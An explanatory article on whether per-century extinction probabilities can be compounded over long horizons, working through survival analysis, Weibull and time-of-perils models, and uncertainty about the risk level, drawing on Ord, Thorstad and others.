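# Whether per-century extinction probabilities can be compounded over long horizons

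## What compounding a century's risk assumes

Researchers who study threats to human survival tend to give a single probability for a single century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance from artificial intelligence (AI) alone at about one in ten. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Published models of the value of preventing such disasters use 20% as a round figure.

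Compounding applies the same 20% risk to every later century. With an 80% chance of surviving each century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two and a 51% chance of surviving three. On this reckoning, a forecaster who gives 20% for the present century also implies a 99.9% chance that humanity will be gone in three thousand years. Whether the first forecast commits anyone to the second depends on what the 20% measures and on what happens to the risk afterwards.

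### Rates, survival and two kinds of ending

The vocabulary comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people, machines and other things last. The *hazard rate* is the chance of ending per unit of time, given survival up to that time. If 200 of 1,000 light bulbs burn out in the first year, 160 in the second and 128 in the third, the number of failures falls but the hazard rate stays at 20% a year, because each year a fifth of the bulbs still working burn out. The *survival function*, written S(t), is the probability of still existing after a time t. For these bulbs it is 80% after one year and 64% after two.

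The *cumulative hazard* is the hazard rate added up over time, and S(t) is e to the power of minus that sum. A steady hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to 1 over a thousand years, so the chance of surviving that long is 1/e, or 37%. Over two thousand years the sum is 2 and the chance is 13.5%. Unlike a probability, a cumulative hazard can therefore exceed 1. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses the similar phrase "cumulative risk" to mean the probability of at least one catastrophe in N periods, which is 1 − (1 − r)^N when each period carries a risk r. At 20% per century for ten centuries, his cumulative risk is 89.3% and the cumulative hazard is 2.23.

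The calculation also depends on which outcome it covers. *Extinction* is the death of all humans. An *existential catastrophe* can also be some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* traces the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord's definition includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if billions of people lived under it.

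So Ord's one in six and the conference's 19% concern different events. Compounding the 19% gives the chance that humans still exist, while compounding Ord's figure gives the chance that they exist and have not lost their prospects for good. Thorstad's journal paper *High risk, low reward* removes this difference by assuming that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Compounding requires a permanent outcome, and both of these are permanent. The same paper cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave a 50% chance of civilisational collapse by 2100. If civilisation can recover from a collapse, compounding Rees's 50% gives the chance of never having one, which is a poor guide to how long humanity lasts.

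### The multiplication

Whatever the risks are, the chance of surviving N centuries is the chance of surviving the first, times the chance of surviving the second given survival of the first, and so on up to the Nth. Compounding assumes that each century carries the same risk r, given survival of the centuries before it, so the product becomes (1 − r)^N.

At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 10.7% chance of lasting ten centuries and about 2 chances in 10 billion of lasting a hundred. At 10%, Ord's figure for AI alone, the chances are 35% and about 3 in 100,000. Halving the risk per century therefore roughly triples the chance of lasting ten centuries but multiplies the chance of lasting a hundred by about 130,000.

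| Risk per century | Risk per year | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | Chance of lasting 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.223% | 5 centuries | 10.7% | 2 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 6 | 0.182% | 6 centuries | 16% | 1 in 83 million |
| 10% | 0.105% | 10 centuries | 35% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.010% | 100 centuries | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 10,000 centuries | 99.9% | 99% |

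If the risk of extinction is a constant r per century, humanity's average lifetime is 1/r centuries, counting the one in which it ends. Ord made this calculation in a 2021 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* He said that humanity would last about six centuries on average at a risk of one in six, and only about a hundred at 1%, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 that humans have already lived through. He used the constant rate to warn what would happen if the risk stayed the same, and concluded that people must reduce it and keep reducing it.

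Dividing a 20% risk per century by 100 gives 0.2% a year, which is slightly too low, because 0.2% a year compounds to only 18.1% over a century. The correct yearly rate is 1 − 0.8^(1/100), or 0.223%, which leaves an 80% chance of surviving the century. Even a small yearly rate makes extinction nearly certain over thousands of years. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, discounted the future by 0.1% a year to account for possible human extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this rate implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years, and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

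Thorstad pushes the formula to a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, he calculates, the risk per century would have to be about 1.6 in a million. (The formula gives nearer 1.8 in a million, which makes no difference to his point.)

If the risk of extinction per century is constant and above zero, the probability of surviving forever is zero. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* complained that this makes extinction guaranteed. Thorstad replied, in what he called a nitpick, that probability 1 is not quite a guarantee, because events with probability zero can happen. A dart, for example, lands on some exact point even though it had zero probability of hitting that point. More usefully, he added that extinction also has probability 1 if the risk falls too slowly.

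### Three assumptions inside the sum

The product rule is undisputed, but using a single number for every century's risk requires three assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

The most obvious assumption is that the risk is the same in every century. A forecaster who has thought hard about the years to 2100 may have no view about 2500. The risk might rise, decline along a smooth curve such as the Weibull model, or stay high for a limited "time of perils" and then drop.

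Compounding also assumes that the forecaster knows the level of risk. Ord warned readers that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. Applied to his 10% for AI, the factor of three gives a range from about 3.3% to 30%. The ends of that range differ ninefold over one century. Over a hundred centuries, the low end leaves a 3.4% chance of survival, and the high end leaves about 3 in 10 quadrillion, which is roughly a hundred trillion times smaller. The uncertainty may also be larger than a factor of three. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on enhanced influenza viruses would set off a pandemic. Both came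 from the same simple model, and they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. When the level of risk is this uncertain, the chance of long-run survival is an average over the possible levels, and compounding one best guess does not give that average.

The remaining assumption is that a danger can strike again after humanity has survived it. A *continuing risk*, such as that of a supervolcanic eruption, lasts as long as people live on a planet with supervolcanoes. A *one-off risk* comes from a single transition and ends with it. If Ord's 10% for AI is the risk from a single transition to a world with very powerful machines, humanity's chance of surviving AI is 90% after one century and still 90% after a hundred. If the same 10% risk recurs every century, the chance after a hundred centuries is the 3 in 100,000 given above.

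Whether dangers recur is a separate question from whether the risk is equal in every century. The total risk could hold steady even if every particular danger were one-off, because new inventions could bring new dangers as fast as people get past the old ones. Supervolcanoes would remain a recurring danger even if better food stores made each eruption less deadly than the last.

### "This century" and "per century"

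The hazard rate for light bulbs comes from counting how often they fail. Beard and colleagues distinguish this *frequentist* notion of probability, based on how often something happens in repeated trials, from the *Bayesian* notion, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes that something will happen. Asteroid strikes and eruptions have left a record to count, but human extinction has not, and nobody can run the trial more than once. The statement "20% by 2100" therefore expresses a degree of belief about a single period. That belief may be well founded, and the forecaster owes reasons for it, but nobody has measured a rate of 20% per century.

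Beliefs about a risk can change even when the danger does not. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* gives an example from climate change. Humanity cut its emissions below the worst path that scientists had considered, which lowered the risk. Separately, climate scientists narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming seem less likely, though the climate was the same as before. Ord's figures also account for the efforts he expects people to make against each threat. They describe this century's risk given its probable response, which is another reason not to apply them to every later century.

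The forum version of Thorstad's argument defined "existential risk pessimism" as the view that per-century existential risk is very high, cited Ord's one in six and the conference's 19% in support, and settled on 20% per century. A reader called Michael objected that both estimates covered only the period to 2100. He doubted that the people who gave them believed the risk was anything like 20% in a typical later century, if no catastrophe had happened by then. Another comment cited a page of *The Precipice* where Ord gives humanity a 50% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

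That last number shows that Ord does not expect the risk to stay at one in six per century. If humanity has a five in six chance of surviving the next hundred years and a one in two chance of surviving the whole of the future, then its chance of surviving all the later centuries, once it has survived the first, is 60%. Those later centuries together carry a risk of 40%, whereas a constant one in six per century would make it 100%.

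Thorstad conceded most of the point. He called the wording "the terminological bane of my existence" and agreed that his definition implied, or at least failed to rule out, high risk in every century, which contradicts what many pessimists believe. An early draft had defined pessimism by this century's risk alone, but he then had to keep repeating that he was assuming constant risk. This made the paper clunky and revealed its conclusion too early, and readers complained. They also complained about the replacement definition. Michael suggested explicitly asking what would follow if a high risk persisted and compounded, without claiming that anyone believes it does. *High risk, low reward* comes close to this. It now defines pessimism as the view that "existential risk this century is very high" and lists constant risk separately, among assumptions it calls restrictive. The change does little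 to weaken Thorstad's argument, which needs only the claim that if pessimists reject the compounded result, they must explain why the risk will fall.

The risk for the next century can also be lower than the long-run rate per century. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Ord put the long-run frequency of a strike by an asteroid ten kilometres across at about one in a million per century. He put the risk for the next hundred years at one in 150 million, because astronomers have searched nearly all the sky and found nothing of that size heading for Earth. Treating the second figure as a per-century rate would understate the long-run risk by a factor of 150.

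### The case for a constant rate

A constant rate is still a sensible place to start because it requires only one number. A model in which the risk drops needs at least a starting level, a final level and a date for the change, and a modeller with no evidence about the year 3000 can get almost any answer by choosing these values. A constant rate also implies that a species that has survived ten centuries faces the same odds in the eleventh as it did in the first. This seems roughly right for dangers from outside humanity, since the chance of a volcanic eruption doesn't depend on how long people have existed. Ord's guess for all such natural risks together is about one in 10,000 per century, and compounding that figure over a hundred centuries looks far less reckless than compounding 20%.

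Thorstad takes the assumption of constant risk seriously because the alternatives need defending too. If technology drives the risk and keeps advancing, anyone who expects the risk to decline has to explain why. He wrote that assigning a probability to a model in which the risk declines is a statement in need of an argument.

One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* looked for an everyday example of a risk that stays high and constant. An infection raises a patient's chance of dying only for a while, and the danger from a bullet that misses is over in a moment. A constant risk of about one in four per period seemed absurd to the commenter, who doubted that even death-row prisoners or kamikaze pilots faced one. Another reader replied that a single shock followed by recovery is probably a bad model for dangers that come from technology. The reply seems right. New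 inventions can renew a technological risk, so illness and injury are only a loose guide to it, and the strangeness of a high, constant risk is only mild evidence against it.

The constant rate can also be read more loosely, as an average across centuries whose risks differ. When a reader asked Thorstad whether one of his per-century figures was such an average, he said that this reading was, roughly, a good idea if risk varies little between centuries and a bad one if it varies a lot. He added that using the average strongly overvalues the future when much of the danger comes early.

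Compounding an average risk can give the wrong chance of survival, even over two centuries. Suppose the risk of extinction is 40% in the first century and zero in the second. The mean is 20%, which compounds to a 64% chance of surviving both centuries, but the true chance is 60%. The mean also gives 1.44 expected completed centuries, when the correct number is 1.2. If the 40% risk fell in the second century instead, the correct number would be 1.6. A constant rate of 22.5% per century does reproduce the 60%, but it puts the chance of surviving the first century at 77%, which is wrong in either case, and it applies the same risk to every later century, whatever those centuries are like. Calculating any such average requires the risk in every century it covers, and an estimate for the years to 2100 gives only the first.

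## Survival when the risk itself changes

When the risk differs from century to century, the cumulative hazard, written H(t), turns the multiplication of survival chances into addition. A century with a 20% risk adds −ln(0.8), or 0.223, to the total, and a century with a 10% risk adds 0.105. The chance of surviving to time t is then

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

whatever order the risks came in. Two centuries at 20% leave a 64% chance of survival. So does one century at 36% followed by a perfectly safe one, because the total is 0.446 either way.

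### The condition for surviving forever

Humanity has a nonzero chance of surviving forever if and only if its cumulative hazard, H(t), stays below some finite number M. The chance of surviving to time t is e^(−H(t)), so with such a limit it never drops below e^(−M). Cumulative hazard can never fall, so without a limit it eventually grows past every number, and the chance of survival approaches zero.

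The same test works on ordinary percentages. A century with risk r adds at least r to the cumulative hazard and, if r is no more than one half, at most 2r. So unless extinction is certain in some century, the cumulative hazard is finite exactly when the risks of all centuries have a finite sum. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) applied this condition to anything whose ending is permanent, such as a species or the data on a hard drive, and called a sequence of risks that meets it "survivable".

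Any constant risk fails the test, however small, and a falling risk can fail it too. Suppose the risk is 20% in the first century, 10% in the second, 6.7% in the third and 20%/n in the nth. The third and fourth centuries each carry at least 5%, so together they add at least 10 percentage points. The next four each carry at least 2.5% and add at least 10 more, the next eight add at least another 10, and so on, so the total grows without limit. If the risk falls as 20%/n² instead (20%, 5%, 2.2% and so on), the risks of all future centuries sum to only 33%, and humanity has a 70% chance of never dying out. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, found that if the hazard rate falls in proportion to t^(−α), the total is finite when α is above 1 and unlimited when α is 1 or less.

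Whether the per-century risks add up to a finite or an infinite total matters less than it sounds. With a risk of 20%/n in century n, humanity is certain to die out eventually, but it still has a 34% chance of lasting a hundred centuries and a 3.4% chance of lasting a billion years. If the risk falls slightly faster, as n^(−1.1), humanity has only about a 9% chance of lasting forever. The chance of surviving to any given date depends on the sum of the risks up to that date.

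Many statistical texts rule out lasting forever by definition. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), a machine-learning paper with a short introduction to survival analysis, lists tending to zero among the properties of a survival function. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, notes that the standard definition of a hazard rate requires the cumulative hazard to be unlimited, and that dropping this requirement allows infinite lifetimes. The convention suits light bulbs and patients, but it is not evidence about humanity. Physics may still impose an end. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that matter may eventually become too unstable to store information.

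### Curves that start at 20%

A forecast of 20% for the first century fits any number of later paths. The Weibull model is a convenient family of them, because one parameter, k, decides whether the risk rises or falls. In the standard form given by NIST's *Weibull Distribution*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, the cumulative hazard is simply t^k. Multiplying by 0.223 and counting t in centuries puts the first century's risk at 20%:

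H(t) = 0.223 × t^k

With k = 1 this is the constant-hazard model. With k = 0.5 the risk is 8.8% in the second century, 3.6% in the tenth and 1.1% in the hundredth. The square root of t has no upper limit, so extinction is still certain, but it comes much later than under constant hazard. The average lifetime is about 40 centuries, though half of such civilisations would be extinct within ten. Half of the first century's hazard falls in its first 25 years, and the hazard rate is infinite at the start, so the formula is unsuitable for comparing 2030 with 2040.

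Engineers use values of k below 1 for products whose manufacturing faults show up early, and values above 1 for parts that wear out, according to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*. With k = 1.5, the risk rises from 20% in the first century to 33.5% in the second and 64% in the tenth.

Rising curves do appear in the literature on extinction. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of altered space forms somewhere and expands, destroying everything it reaches. A bubble can come from anywhere in the region whose signals have had time to arrive, and that region of space and time grows as t⁴. The chance of survival is therefore e^(−(t/τ)^4), for some timescale τ, which is a Weibull curve with k = 4. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a scenario in which the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption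 grows exponentially, the hazard rises in a straight line, and if it starts from zero the cumulative hazard grows as t², or k = 2. At 20% in the first century, k = 2 cuts the chance of survival to 2 in 10 billion after only ten centuries. (Another version of the scenario puts a ceiling on the hazard, so the risk ends up constant.)

A hazard that grows exponentially eventually exceeds any Weibull hazard. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models the danger as depending on how many people or groups can use a civilisation-ending technology. If the median lifetime of a civilisation is 600 years when that number is constant, growth of 1% a year in the number cuts the median to about 190 years.

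If the risk halves every century, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the risks sum to 40% and the chance of surviving forever is 65%. Eubanks analyses a nearly identical case in which the hazard, instead of the probability, shrinks by a fixed factor b each period. The total hazard over an infinite future then equals that of 1/(1 − b) periods at the starting level. With b = 0.5, this is the hazard of two centuries at 20% risk each, so the chance of surviving forever is 64%.

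The time of perils in the table has two centuries at 20% risk, followed by 0.1% per century. A one-off risk is the extreme case, in which no risk remains afterwards. *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats artificial superintelligence as a one-off danger, but concedes that some risk might persist after the transition, which would turn the one-off curve into a time of perils. In the last row of the table, the first century of every ten is perilous, and the other nine carry a risk of 0.1% each.

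| Curve | Risk in second century | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | Chance of lasting 100 centuries | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising Weibull, k = 1.5 | 33.5% | 0.09% | about 1 in 10^97 | zero |
| Constant | 20% | 10.7% | 2 in 10 billion | zero |
| Falling Weibull, k = 0.5 | 8.8% | 49% | 10.7% | zero |
| Risk halves every century | 10% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Two perilous centuries, then 0.1% | 20% | 63% | 58% | zero |
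| One-off risk | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One perilous century in every ten | 0.1% | 79% | 9.8% | zero |

All seven rows are consistent with the same forecast for the first century, but by the hundredth, the chances of survival range from 80% to almost zero. The second century's risk doesn't reliably predict the order of the rows, since the time of perils curve matches the constant curve for two centuries and then ends up far above it.

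Under the falling Weibull, risk declines forever, whereas the post-peril risk stays at 0.1% per century, so the Weibull survival curve must eventually overtake the time-of-perils curve. It does so after about five million years, when the chance of having survived is below 1 in 10^21 on either curve.

The size of the risk matters as much as how it changes over time. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) describes a longer period of peril, with a risk of 10% per century for ten centuries, followed by a risk of 0.1% per century. Only 35% of civilisations would survive those ten centuries, but the average future would last about 350 centuries, compared with nine if the risk stayed at 10%. Nearly all of that average comes from the minority that reach the safer period.

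### When the clock starts

A Weibull curve needs a date for t = 0, and the table implicitly uses the present. Someone who believes that species become safer with age might instead use the appearance of the first Homo sapiens, about 2,000 centuries ago.

The calculation uses the rule for conditional survival, which *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* also sets out. Something that has reached t₀ has a chance S(t₁)/S(t₀) of reaching t₁, so only the hazard between t₀ and t₁ counts. For k = 0.5 and a clock that began 2,000 centuries ago, the hazard over the next century is proportional to √2,001 − √2,000, or 0.01118. The hazard over the next ten centuries is proportional to √2,010 − √2,000, or 0.11166, which is 9.99 times as much. If the next century's risk is 20%, the chance of surviving all ten is therefore 0.8^9.99, or 10.8%, compared with 10.7% under the constant-hazard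 model.

The reason is that the hazard rate for k = 0.5 is inversely proportional to the square root of age, so only a large relative change in age makes much difference. Going from one century old to ten is a large change, while going from 2,000 to 2,010 is hardly any change at all. Intermediate starting dates give intermediate answers, always with k = 0.5 and a 20% risk in the next hundred years:

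| Clock starts | Chance of lasting 10 more centuries | Chance of lasting 100 more centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 49% | 10.7% |
| 1945, with the first nuclear weapons | 30% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 years ago | 15% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 200,000 years ago | 10.8% | 2.7 in 10 billion |

Moving the start back 81 years, to 1945, lowers the probability of surviving a hundred centuries by a factor of ten. Anyone who uses a Weibull curve for human survival therefore has to defend the starting date as carefully as the value of k.

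The oldest clock also makes humanity's survival so far almost impossible. If k is 0.5 and the next century carries a 20% risk, earlier centuries must have been even more dangerous, and humanity's chance of surviving all 2,000 of them would have been about 1 in 10^388. Even a constant 20% risk per century gives only 1 in 10^194. Whatever could produce a 20% risk today must therefore be recent, and its clock should start when it appeared. The decline in risk matters only if the clock starts then. Older dangers can keep their own clocks. The cumulative hazards of independent dangers add up, so a modeller can put asteroids on a flat curve and a new technology on a steep one, then sum the two.

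If the hazard declines exponentially, for example by halving every century, a forecast for the present century determines the hazard in every later century, regardless of when the decline began. But the same curve doubles the hazard with each century further back, so the decline cannot have begun long ago.

### A floor under the risk

A decline can also stop before it reaches zero. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, models decaying risk as

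r(t) = r₀ e^(−λt) + r∞

where λ sets the speed of the decay and r∞ is the floor, the level of risk that remains however much time passes. The report calls r₀ the starting risk, but the risk at time zero is really r₀ + r∞, which makes little difference when the floor is low.

A floor of 1% per century can be added to the curve that halves every century, with r₀ set at 19% so that the risk in the first century is still 20%. From the sixth century on, the floor is larger than the decaying part. The floor lowers humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries from 65% to 60%, a hundred centuries from 65% to 24%, and a thousand centuries from 65% to about 3 in 100,000. Once the floor dominates, survival declines exponentially again, as in the constant-hazard model but at a lower rate.

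Muñoz Morán uses a floor of about this size in a worked example of the time of perils. The risk is 20% over the first century and 0.01% (1 in 10,000) a year afterwards, so the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 30%. A reader of the report calculated that, with this floor, the chance of surviving a further million years after the perils end is about 1 in 10^43. The reader found this implausible, because a technological civilisation that had already lasted two million years ought to have a decent chance of reaching three million.

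The same floor matters little over a single century, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year leaves a 99% chance of survival. In general, a floor of 1/n per period hardly matters for horizons much shorter than n periods and practically rules out survival for horizons much longer. The reader's figure therefore shows that Muñoz Morán's setting is unsuitable for questions about millions of years, but not that it is wrong for the next thousand. The reader's intuition about the two-million-year-old civilisation also rests partly on the fact that long survival is evidence of low risk when nobody knows the level.

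A much lower floor on the risk eventually has the same effect. Sittler writes that an independent risk of one in a million per century would make it "virtually impossible" to survive for a billion years. This slightly overstates the point, since the cumulative hazard over that time is 10 and the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000, the same as the Stern Review's rate gives over 10,000 years. The floor set by cosmic catastrophes seems to be lower still, since *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* concludes that they are highly unlikely to annihilate life on Earth within the next billion years.

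Sandberg and Armstrong show how a floor under the risk can defeat even a very effective defence. They consider an entity that keeps backup copies of itself in different places and replaces any that are lost. If each copy has an independent 20% chance of destruction per period, the chance of losing all N at once is 0.2^N. Starting with one copy and adding another each time the elapsed time doubles is enough to keep the total hazard finite, and gives about a 70% chance of lasting forever. Adding one each time the elapsed time grows tenfold is too slow to keep it finite. These results require the copies' risks to be independent. Any event that destroys every copy together sets a minimum risk that adding copies cannot reduce, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect such events to dominate in practice.

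Medical statisticians disagree about a similar plateau in "cure models", where the chance of avoiding a disease levels off above zero because some patients will never get it, much as the one-off curve levels off at 80%. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, object that such a plateau ignores other events that can happen first. Among 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model estimated that about 84% of the younger patients and 87% of the older ones were cured. But the older patients had a much higher rate of death in remission, and many of those classed as cured had died of something else before they could relapse. Similarly, a civilisation can get past one danger for good and still be destroyed by another, so the 80% plateau is its chance of surviving that one danger, and its overall chance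 of survival is lower.

### Perils that come back

Muñoz Morán generalises the time of perils, which has a single dangerous period, to any number of "great filters", the economist Robin Hanson's term for hurdles that a civilisation must pass to last. In this model, high-risk and low-risk eras alternate, each with its own length and constant risk. In an example with two filters, a perilous century is followed by 500 quieter years, another perilous century and then 10,100 quiet years. If each perilous century carries a 20% risk of extinction and each quiet year carries 0.01%, humanity has a 22% chance of surviving the whole period. If the second perilous century were quiet instead, the chance would be 27%.

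A few extra filters of this size have a limited effect on survival, because each multiplies the chance of survival by 0.8 once. A large number of filters can reduce that chance much further, even if each filter is small. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) writes the fraction of civilisations that survive N independent threats as the product f₁f₂…f_N, so every added threat lowers it. Sittler gives the example of 500 technologies that a civilisation must invent to reach maturity, each with a 1% chance of destroying it. Less than 0.7% of civilisations would survive all 500.

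Those 500 technologies are a finite list, so the cumulative hazard stops growing at about 5. If new filters keep arriving forever, humanity can last indefinitely only if their risks have a finite sum, which is the same condition that applies to the risks of successive centuries. One perilous century in every ten doesn't meet that condition. Over long periods it is equivalent to a constant risk of 2.3% per century, and the chance of lasting a thousand centuries is about 8 in 100 billion.

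During a quiet era, nobody could tell this curve from a one-off risk by looking at the record. Putter and Andersen illustrate the difficulty with 5,000 simulated lifetimes whose hazard comes in waves and drops almost to zero between peaks. When they cut off the observations during the first lull, survival seemed to have levelled off at about 55%. Standard statistical tests supported a plateau and indicated that the follow-up was long enough to establish it. When they extended the observations to the second lull, the tests again supported a plateau, this time at 25%, although the true curve goes to zero. In the table's last row, a civilisation would likewise have lived through nine quiet centuries before the next dangerous one began.

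## Survival when the level of risk is unknown

A forecaster's estimate of a 20% extinction risk for the coming century can be an average of different risks she considers possible. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the world is safe, with no extinction risk, and a 50% chance that it is dangerous, with a 40% risk in every century. Her forecast for the first century is then 20%. Compounding that figure gives humanity a 10.7% chance of surviving ten centuries. But humanity is certain to survive that long in the safe world and has a 0.6^10, or 0.6%, chance in the dangerous one, so her beliefs imply an average chance of 50.3%, nearly five times the compounded figure. Over a hundred centuries, her beliefs imply a 50% chance of survival, while compounding gives 2 in 10 billion.

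Her estimate of the risk also falls if humanity survives. Of the 80% chance of surviving the first century, 50 percentage points come from the safe world and 30 from the dangerous one. After one safe century she should therefore put the probability of the dangerous world at 30/80, or 37.5%, and the risk for the second century at 37.5% of 40%, which is 15%. After ten safe centuries, her estimate for the next century is 0.24%. The estimate falls because survival is evidence that she probably lives in the safe world, not because either world has become safer.

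### Why the order matters

The general rule is Jensen's inequality. If R is the unknown risk per century and E[ ] means the average over a forecaster's beliefs, then

E[(1 − R)^N] ≥ (1 − E[R])^N

Averaging the compounded chances of survival never gives a lower figure than compounding the average risk. This is because low risks help long-run survival more than equally distant high risks hurt it. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% per century raises the chance of lasting ten centuries by 24 percentage points, while raising it from 20% to 30% lowers that chance by only 8. The two figures are equal if the forecaster is certain of the level of risk. They are also equal if N is 1, so a forecast for a single century doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is about that level.

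The gap can be large even if zero risk is ruled out. If the danger from AI recurred every century, and the low, middle and high ends of Ord's range (3.3%, 10% and 30%) were equally likely, humanity would have a 1.1% chance of surviving it for a hundred centuries. Nearly all of that chance comes from the lowest level. Compounding the mean of the three, 14.4%, gives a survival chance of about 1 in 6 million.

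These results depend on the unknown level of risk staying the same from one century to the next. If the risk were instead drawn independently each century, with even odds of 0% and 40%, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 0.8^10, or 10.7%, and compounding the average would be correct. Surviving one century would then provide no evidence about the risk in the next. If each draw lasted ten centuries, the chance of surviving a hundred would be 0.1%, compared with 50% if the level never changed and 2 in 10 billion if it were redrawn every century. The true frequency of supervolcanic eruptions is plausibly fixed but unknown. The danger from inventions that nobody has made yet looks more like a risk that is redrawn repeatedly, so averaging over possible levels offers less reassurance about it.

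### A continuous range of rates

Beliefs about risk usually cover a range, and one convenient distribution for them comes from research on why people and animals prefer rewards now to rewards later. Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that a survival function can double as a discount function, because a reward with a 60% chance of arriving is worth 60% as much as one in hand. He describes a 1998 proposal by Sozou to treat the hazard rate as constant but unknown, with an exponential distribution of beliefs about it. Rates near zero are the most likely under this distribution, and higher rates are steadily less likely.

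To match a 20% risk in the first century, the mean rate, λ, has to be 0.25 per century. Averaging the survival curve over all rates then gives

S(t) = ∫ 4e^(−4λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 4/(4 + t) = 1/(1 + 0.25t)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Humanity has a 29% chance of lasting ten centuries and a 3.8% chance of lasting a hundred. The risk in the nth century, for a civilisation that has reached it, is 1/(n + 4), so it falls from 20% in the first to 16.7% in the second and 7.1% in the tenth. The median lifetime is four centuries, not much longer than the 3.1 centuries under a known 20%. The two curves differ mainly in their tails.

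The formula also confirms what the reader of Muñoz Morán's report said. A civilisation that has survived two million years has a 67% chance of reaching three million, even though the risk in each possible world is constant over time.

Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the same curve two centuries ago using an urn, as Ord recounts in *The Lindy Effect*. The urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Laplace assumed that every proportion was equally likely at the outset, so after n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If a white ball stands for a safe century, the risk starts at 50% and falls to 20% after three safe centuries, then to 1/6, 1/7 and so on, exactly as in the exponential case. A forecaster with Sozou's distribution and a 20% first-century risk therefore assigns the same risk to each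 future century as someone who started with Laplace's assumption and has seen three safe centuries.

### Ord's account of the Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. A book that has been in print for three hundred years, for example, will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Ord shows that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate is enough to produce this effect, even if the things themselves do not become more durable with age.

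He assumes that the rate is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum K. The average survival curve is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

The exponential term soon becomes negligible, leaving the power law 1/(Kt). Doubling the time then halves the chance of survival, whereas under a known constant rate it squares it. In the long run, something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t years. For a first-century risk of 20%, K must be 0.464 per century, which corresponds to a maximum risk of 37% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 21% over ten centuries and 2.2% over a hundred.

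The effect can persist even when the hazard rises. Ord lets the rate grow as a power of time, with an unknown multiplier that is again uniform between zero and some maximum. The tail is still a power law, but a steeper one. Under the rising Weibull curve with k = 2, a known 20% risk in the first century leaves 2 chances in 10 billion of lasting ten centuries. With a uniform spread over the multiplier and the same 20% risk in the first century, the chance is 2.2%. The forecast risk climbs to 48% in the third century and then declines, reaching 17% in the eleventh, even though the hazard keeps rising in every world the forecaster considers possible. The forecast declines because the worlds that survive that long are almost all ones where the hazard started very low.

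One limit of this result is that the Lindy effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, because the tail of the survival curve then becomes exponential too. Ord suggests this may be why human lifespans don't show the effect. If a danger grows by 1% a year, the forecast hazard settles at about 1% a year, or 63% per century, however low it started. The risk to civilisation could follow this pattern if the number of people able to end it grows exponentially.

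The other limit applies if the rate certainly exceeds some positive minimum. Suppose the forecaster is sure that the risk is at least 1% per century, spreads her beliefs exponentially above that and still puts the risk for the first century at 20%. The minimum hardly changes the chance of surviving ten centuries, which is 27% instead of 29%. But it lowers the chance of surviving a hundred centuries from 3.8% to 1.5%, and a thousand from 0.4% to about 2 in 10 million. Long survival makes the higher rates improbable, so the estimated risk per century falls toward the minimum and the survival curve approaches an exponential again.

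### Predicting from age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott obtained a power law without mentioning hazard rates. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) restates his argument, first published in 1993. If someone observes a thing at no special moment in its lifetime, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of that lifetime. In that case, its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For *Homo sapiens*, at 200,000 years old, that means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

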